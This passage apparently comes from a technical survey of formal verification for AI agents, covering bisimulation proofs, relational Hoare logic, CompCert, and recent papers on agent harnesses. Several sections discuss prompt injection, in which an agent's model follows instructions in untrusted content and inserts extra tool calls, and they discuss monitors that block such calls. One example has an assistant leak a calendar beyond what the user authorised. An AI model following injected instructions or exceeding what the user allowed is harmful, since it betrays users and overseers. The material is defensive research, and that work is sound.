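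Even a complete policy can't determine what an ambiguous request means. If Ana has two open invoices and writes "please charge my card for the invoice", the policy can specify how to charge for either invoice but not which one she means. An ioco specification whose author foresaw this can make a question the only permitted output and let Ana's answer determine the permitted charge. With only the rule "charge the invoice the customer requested", the grader has to guess which invoice she meant. People judging SABench's writes faced a similar problem and often reached no clear majority on what the user had authorised.

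Requests can also change during a run. Elkoussy and Perez fix their rules before the agent starts, and leave rules that adapt to new information for future work. If Ana writes "actually, leave it until Friday" after the assistant has looked up her invoice, an assistant that waits as she asked will fail a fixed rule that requires a charge in this run.

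## Proving that an agent matches a reference system

A proof can cover every possible run, whereas tests and monitors cover only the runs that took place. But a proof needs an exact description of both systems, and nobody has one for a language model's choices. Most proofs about agents therefore concern the software around the model, and they hold whatever the model outputs.

### A simulation proof for two billing workflows

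Suppose an engineer speeds up a billing workflow by batching its reads. The old version, our reference, looks up the customer, opens the invoice, charges the card and emails a receipt. The new version fetches the customer and the invoice in one call, then charges the card and emails the receipt. Both are ordinary programs without a language model. We want to prove that they make the same writes, which are the charge and the email, so we treat reads as internal steps.

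To do this, we look for a relation between the programs' states that holds at the start and survives every pair of matching steps. Each program runs on its own copy of the data, and in every row below the two copies must also be equal:

| The reference has | The new version has | What else must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Done nothing | Done nothing | Nothing |
| Read the customer | Done nothing | The reference's customer details match the record |
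| Read both | Read both | Both hold the same customer and invoice |
| Charged the card | Charged the card | Both got the same response |
| Sent the receipt | Sent the receipt | Both return "Done" |

The proof checks each step:

1. We start both programs on equal data, so the first row holds.
2. If the reference looks up the customer, the new version waits. This gives the second row.
3. If the reference then opens the invoice, the new version makes its batched read. Nobody has changed the data, so both programs hold the same details, as the third row requires.
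4. If the new version makes its batched read first, the reference makes whichever reads it has left. This also gives the third row.
5. From there, both programs work out the charge from the same details, so they make the same charge and get the same response. The same argument covers the receipt.

By induction, the writes match in runs of any length, and the relation is a weak bisimulation. One program may wait while the other moves, so we also have to rule out endless waiting. Otherwise a program that repeats a read forever would match one that has stopped. The usual solution is to define a number that falls whenever only one program moves. Here it can be the number of reads the reference has left.

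Step 3 fails if other people can edit the data. An accountant might correct Ana's email address and the amount on her invoice after the reference has looked her up but before it opens the invoice. The reference then charges the new amount and emails the old address. If the batched read fetches both records at the same instant, the new version can never make this mistake, so the two are not equivalent. But the new version still refines the reference, because the reference could make the same writes if nobody edited the data between its two reads.

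### Proofs about pairs of programs

Nick Benton (2004) introduced relational Hoare logic in *Simple Relational Correctness Proofs for Static Analyses and Program Transformations*. It extends the statements {P} C {Q}, which we used for separation logic, to two programs:

{P} C₁ ~ C₂ {Q}

This means that if the starting states of C₁ and C₂ satisfy P, their final states satisfy Q. Both conditions describe pairs of states, as in "the payment records are the same in both". (Versions of the logic differ on what they require if only one program finishes.) We can prove a sequence in parts:

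If {P} C₁ ~ C₂ {R} and {R} D₁ ~ D₂ {Q}, then {P} C₁; D₁ ~ C₂; D₂ {Q}

In the billing example, C₁ and C₂ are the reads, D₁ and D₂ are the writes, and R is the third row of the table. If the engineer later changes how the program reads, only the first part needs a new proof.

A product program combines the agent and the reference system into a single program, which an ordinary verifier can check. Gilles Barthe, Juan Manuel Crespo and César Kunz (2011) developed a general form of this method in *Relational Verification Using Product Programs*. For billing, the product runs both workflows on separate copies of the data and asserts at the end that the payment records match. Alternating between the workflows one invoice at a time can make the proof much easier, because the verifier only has to show that the records still match after both have handled each invoice. If the product ran the whole reference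 workflow first on a thousand invoices, the verifier would need a full description of a thousand payments before it could compare anything.

We can check a rule such as "never charge twice" one run at a time, but to check equivalence we have to consider all the possible runs together. Suppose the reference sometimes emails the receipt and sometimes texts it, while the new version always emails it. Each run of the new version is one the reference could have produced, so we only find the difference by considering all the new version's possible runs and noticing that none contains a text message. Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider call a condition on a whole set of runs a hyperproperty (*Hyperproperties*, 2010).

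If two systems are deterministic, one pair of runs with the same inputs but different charges refutes their equivalence. If they make hidden choices, another run of the second system on the same inputs might match the first system's run, so we have to show that no such run does.

### What CompCert guarantees

*Formal Verification of a Realistic Compiler* (Leroy, 2009) describes the proof of correctness for CompCert, a compiler for the C programming language. The source program is the reference. In simplified form, the theorem is that if the source program has no undefined behaviour, such as reading past the end of an array, the compiled program does only what the source program allows. This is refinement, because C leaves some choices open, such as the order in which a program evaluates parts of an expression.

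| The theorem preserves | It does not cover |
|---|---|
| Calls to outside functions, with their arguments, results and order | Running time and memory use |
| Reads and writes of "volatile" variables, which programs use to communicate with devices | Internal steps and ordinary variables |
| Whether the program ends, and its exit code | Source programs with undefined behaviour |

By this standard, our two billing workflows differ, because a batched read is a different outside call from two separate reads.

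The guarantee also assumes that the formal descriptions of C and of the processor's instructions are accurate, and that the proof checker and the unproved tools around the compiler, such as the assembler, work correctly. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Xuejun Yang and colleagues (2011) tested compilers with random programs. They found bugs in CompCert's unproved parts, but found no wrong code from the proved parts in about six CPU-years of testing.

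Leroy mainly proved that the compiled program can match each step of the source program. Since the compiled program is deterministic once we fix the answers it gets from outside, the proof also shows that it does nothing else. The same method would work for a rewritten harness if we count the model's outputs as answers from outside.

### An agent and a reference that ignores untrusted content

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) applies relational proofs to agents that read untrusted content, such as emails from strangers. In its PlanTERS framework, a trusted planner fixes the agent's tool calls before the agent reads any such content, and a monitor allows or denies each call. The reference agent runs the same plan under the same monitor as the real agent, but its model never follows instructions in untrusted content. The real agent's model may follow them, and in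 the main version it does so by inserting extra calls between the steps of the plan.

PlanTERS does not require the two agents to act alike. It compares what an outside observer can learn from them. Two runs of an agent *leak* a pair of secrets, such as two possible versions of a user's calendar, if

- one run has the first secret and the other has the second,
- both runs receive the same untrusted content, and
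- the observer sees a difference between them.

The agent is *relatively secure* if, whenever two of its runs leak a pair of secrets, two runs of the reference with the same starting memory leak that pair too. This hyperproperty involves four runs. The two reference runs must receive the same untrusted content as each other, but it may differ from what the agent received.

That freedom makes relative security much weaker than equivalence. In one of Dongol's examples, an assistant is allowed to send the user's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. If it also sends the calendar in reply to an email that doesn't request a meeting, it is still relatively secure, because the sender could have got the calendar by requesting one. Dongol acknowledges that the assistant has exceeded what the user authorised. Under SABench, the reply would count as collateral damage.

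### The effect simulation

The proof of Dongol's main theorem shows something closer to equivalence. The theorem covers agents whose monitor withdraws certain tools at the first untrusted read and never restores them. These must include every tool that the untrusted content could cause the model to call. The proof relates an agent in state a, with its monitor in state μ, to a reference in state aᵥ, with its monitor in state μᵥ, if

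RA(a, aᵥ) and μ = μᵥ and (taint(a) ⇒ deny(μ))

RA relates corresponding states of the two agents. Taint(a) means that untrusted content has entered the model's context, and deny(μ) means that the monitor refuses the withdrawn tools. Every step of the agent preserves this relation:

| The agent | The monitor | The reference |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the next step of the plan | Gives both agents the same answer | Takes the same step |
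| Requests an inserted call | Denies it and stays in the same state | Waits |
| Takes an internal step | Does nothing | Waits or takes an internal step |

An effect in PlanTERS is a trusted input, an allowed read or an allowed call, so a denied call has no effect. Every completed run of the agent therefore has a reference run with exactly the same effects. Dongol notes that this is more than relative security requires. If a billing agent meets the theorem's conditions, untrusted content can't cause a second charge, even one that no outsider would see.

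But if the plan requires charging a card after reading an untrusted invoice, and the monitor has withdrawn the charging tool, the agent can't make the charge. The proof doesn't detect this failure, because the monitor stops the reference system too. Dongol points out that any agent is relatively secure under a monitor that denies every call, so we have to check separately that the agent completes its task.

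PlanTERS consists of about 31,600 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, including proofs about 25 small example agents. By my count, ten are secure, nine are not, and the verdict for the other six depends on what the observer sees or on a further assumption. For instance, one agent is secure if the observer sees only the messages it receives, but not if the observer also sees the step at which each message arrives. Many of the "secure" verdicts cover only one way the model might deviate from the plan.

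Dongol generated the proofs with help from Claude Code, and the paper reports a separate check that its definitions and theorems match the Isabelle versions. This division of work is sensible because Isabelle can check a proof but not whether a definition means what its author intended.

The most important exclusion is agents whose model chooses every call. They have no plan fixed before the first untrusted read, so there is no reference agent to compare them with. This excludes ordinary tool-calling agents like those in LIMBO and SABench. PlanTERS also leaves out:

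- harmful actions that reveal nothing to the observer
- mistakes by the planner
- groups of agents
- probabilities
- tools whose reply depends on the call, such as a search engine

### Are two tool protocols bisimilar?

*Formal Semantics for Agentic Tool Protocols* (Schlapbach, 2026) compares the Model Context Protocol with Schema-Guided Dialogue, a research framework in which a model reads a service's description to learn which details to collect from the user. Schlapbach describes both in the π-calculus, a notation for communicating processes. A mapping Φ turns each service, such as booking a flight, into a tool with the same name, description and parameters. Schlapbach claims in the main theorem that each service is strongly bisimilar to the tool it becomes.

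The definitions in the paper don't support this claim, for three reasons:

- **An extra step.** After a call, the tool checks its parameters in a separate internal step, which the service has no way to match. Strong bisimulation requires a match, although weak bisimulation would not.
- **Different checks.** As written, the rule for a service checks only that the required details are present. The tool's schema also restricts their types and permitted values. If an airport isn't on the list, the service goes ahead with the booking and the tool returns an error, so even weak bisimulation tells them apart.
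- **Missing approval.** A service can require the user's approval before it acts. Φ drops this requirement, so the tool acts without asking. The theorem ignores the difference because approval isn't among the actions it compares.

Schlapbach shows that Φ can't be reversed because it loses the approval requirement. The paper proposes an extended protocol, MCP+, which records each tool's side effects, approval rule, possible failures and dependencies. It claims that MCP+ and Schema-Guided Dialogue correspond exactly. But MCP+ distinguishes writing from deleting, while a service has only a yes-or-no flag for approval. If we convert a tool that deletes accounts into a service and back, it becomes a tool that writes.

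Schlapbach wrote the proofs by hand and suggests that a proof assistant would expose any remaining gaps. The theorem could probably be repaired by using weak bisimulation, giving both sides the same checks, and making approval a visible action.

Even a repaired theorem would apply only to the protocols. The calculus doesn't describe how a model reads a description or chooses a call, so it doesn't support Schlapbach's inference that if a model can use an unfamiliar service under one protocol, a model can use the corresponding tool under the other. Schlapbach leaves the probabilities of the model's choices to future work.

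### Typed agent programs

*λ_A* (Liu, 2026) defines a small programming language for agents, with constructs for calling a model, calling a tool and repeating a loop at most n times. Liu proves that a program that passes the language's type checks either returns a value of the right type or stops with a defined error. Liu also proves that a loop ends within n rounds if every call to a model or tool ends and each round starts at most one further round, as is usual in agent loops. These guarantees hold whatever text the model returns. Liu checked 42 theorems in Coq.

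Liu also proves that the grouping of stages in a pipeline doesn't matter:

(a ≫ b) ≫ c ≡ a ≫ (b ≫ c)

Here ≫ passes the output of one stage to the next, and ≡ means that both sides return the same value for every input. Both sides of this law run the same stages in the same order, so they also make the same tool calls. But ≡ doesn't compare tool calls, so assistants A and B count as equivalent under it. The definition also assumes that a model always gives the same output for the same input, and hosted models don't always do that.

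To apply any of these theorems to a real agent, we have to translate its configuration into λ_A. Liu tested this translation but did not prove it correct. A proof like CompCert's needs a formal definition of what the source means, and none exists for these configuration files. The files are also often incomplete. Liu inspected 50 warnings about missing parts, and in 23 cases Python code or an environment variable supplied the part. Two agents with identical configuration files can therefore behave differently.

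### Coordinating several agents

A message sequence chart shows each participant as a vertical line and each message as an arrow between lines. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) uses these charts to define a language for groups of agents. A developer writes one workflow for the whole group, and a procedure called projection derives a separate program for each agent.

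The separate programs sometimes need messages that the workflow doesn't mention. Suppose one agent decides whether there is another invoice to process, and a second agent writes a report on each invoice. The second agent can't know when to stop unless the first tells it. Projection adds control messages for such decisions, and the equivalence theorem ignores them:

- For every run M of the workflow, the separate programs have a run M̂ with erase(M̂) = M.
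- For every completed run M̂ of the separate programs, erase(M̂) is a run of the workflow.

Here "erase" deletes the control messages. Bollig and colleagues also prove that the agents can't deadlock, which means that every partial run can continue to completion. They checked all these results in the proof assistant Lean 4. The theorems cover only finite runs. They don't model what happens inside a call to a model, a tool or a person, and they assume that the call can return any value of the right type.

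The theorem does not guarantee that a workflow gives the right answer. In a small experiment, Bollig and colleagues asked six models to write workflows for evaluating arithmetic expressions. Three models never produced a valid workflow. The other three produced 28 valid workflows. The theorem applies to all 28, and all ran to completion, but only 22 gave the right answer. GPT-4.1 wrote a valid workflow on its first attempt in all ten runs, but four of the ten gave the wrong answer.

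### Proving rules about the order of events

*Compositional Temporal Specifications for Interaction Trees* (Yang, Yin and Chen, 2026) presents iBuchi, a language for describing which sequences of events a program may produce. It is built on choice trees and can describe endless runs as well as finite ones. A program satisfies a specification if every trace of the program does, whatever answers the environment gives. Yang and colleagues verified the framework in Rocq (formerly Coq).

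The opening example is a program that requests memory. It must either report an error if the request fails or eventually free the memory. Rules can also depend on earlier events. For example, after a program frees a memory location, it must never read, write or free that location again. A similar rule for a billing agent would be never to refund the same payment twice. A monitor can check whether one run follows this rule, and a proof would show that every run does.

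Yang and colleagues designed iBuchi for ordinary programs. If we used it for an agent and treated the model's outputs as answers from the environment, the proof would have to cover every possible output. A harness that passes every requested call to the payment service can't satisfy "never charge twice", because some possible output requests a second charge. The harness would have to block the second charge itself.

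### Including the model's choices

Suppose a harness keeps a lasting record of the invoices for which it has requested a charge, and refuses any second request for the same invoice. If the payment service carries out each request at most once, we can prove that no model can charge for an invoice twice. A company using the harness can then change the model without repeating the proof. But the proof also covers a model that never charges anyone and one that charges for an invoice the customer didn't mean, so two models that share this limit may still make different choices within it.

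To prove that two models make the same choices, we would need a relation between their internal states that holds after every token. If the two are copies of one model, receive the same text and random numbers, and do their arithmetic in the same order, that relation is equality. Nobody knows of a suitable relation between two large models trained differently.

Combining a proof with a measurement is more realistic. *Formal Certification of Code-Based Cryptographic Proofs* (Gilles Barthe, Benjamin Grégoire and Santiago Zanella Béguelin, 2009) extends relational Hoare logic to programs that make random choices. A standard argument in cryptography, similar to our earlier bound for agents run side by side, shows that the probability of any outcome differs between two programs by at most the probability that they diverge.

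For two billing agents, we could prove that they can diverge only if their models choose differently, then estimate the probability of that from repeated runs. The final claim would be only as reliable as that estimate.
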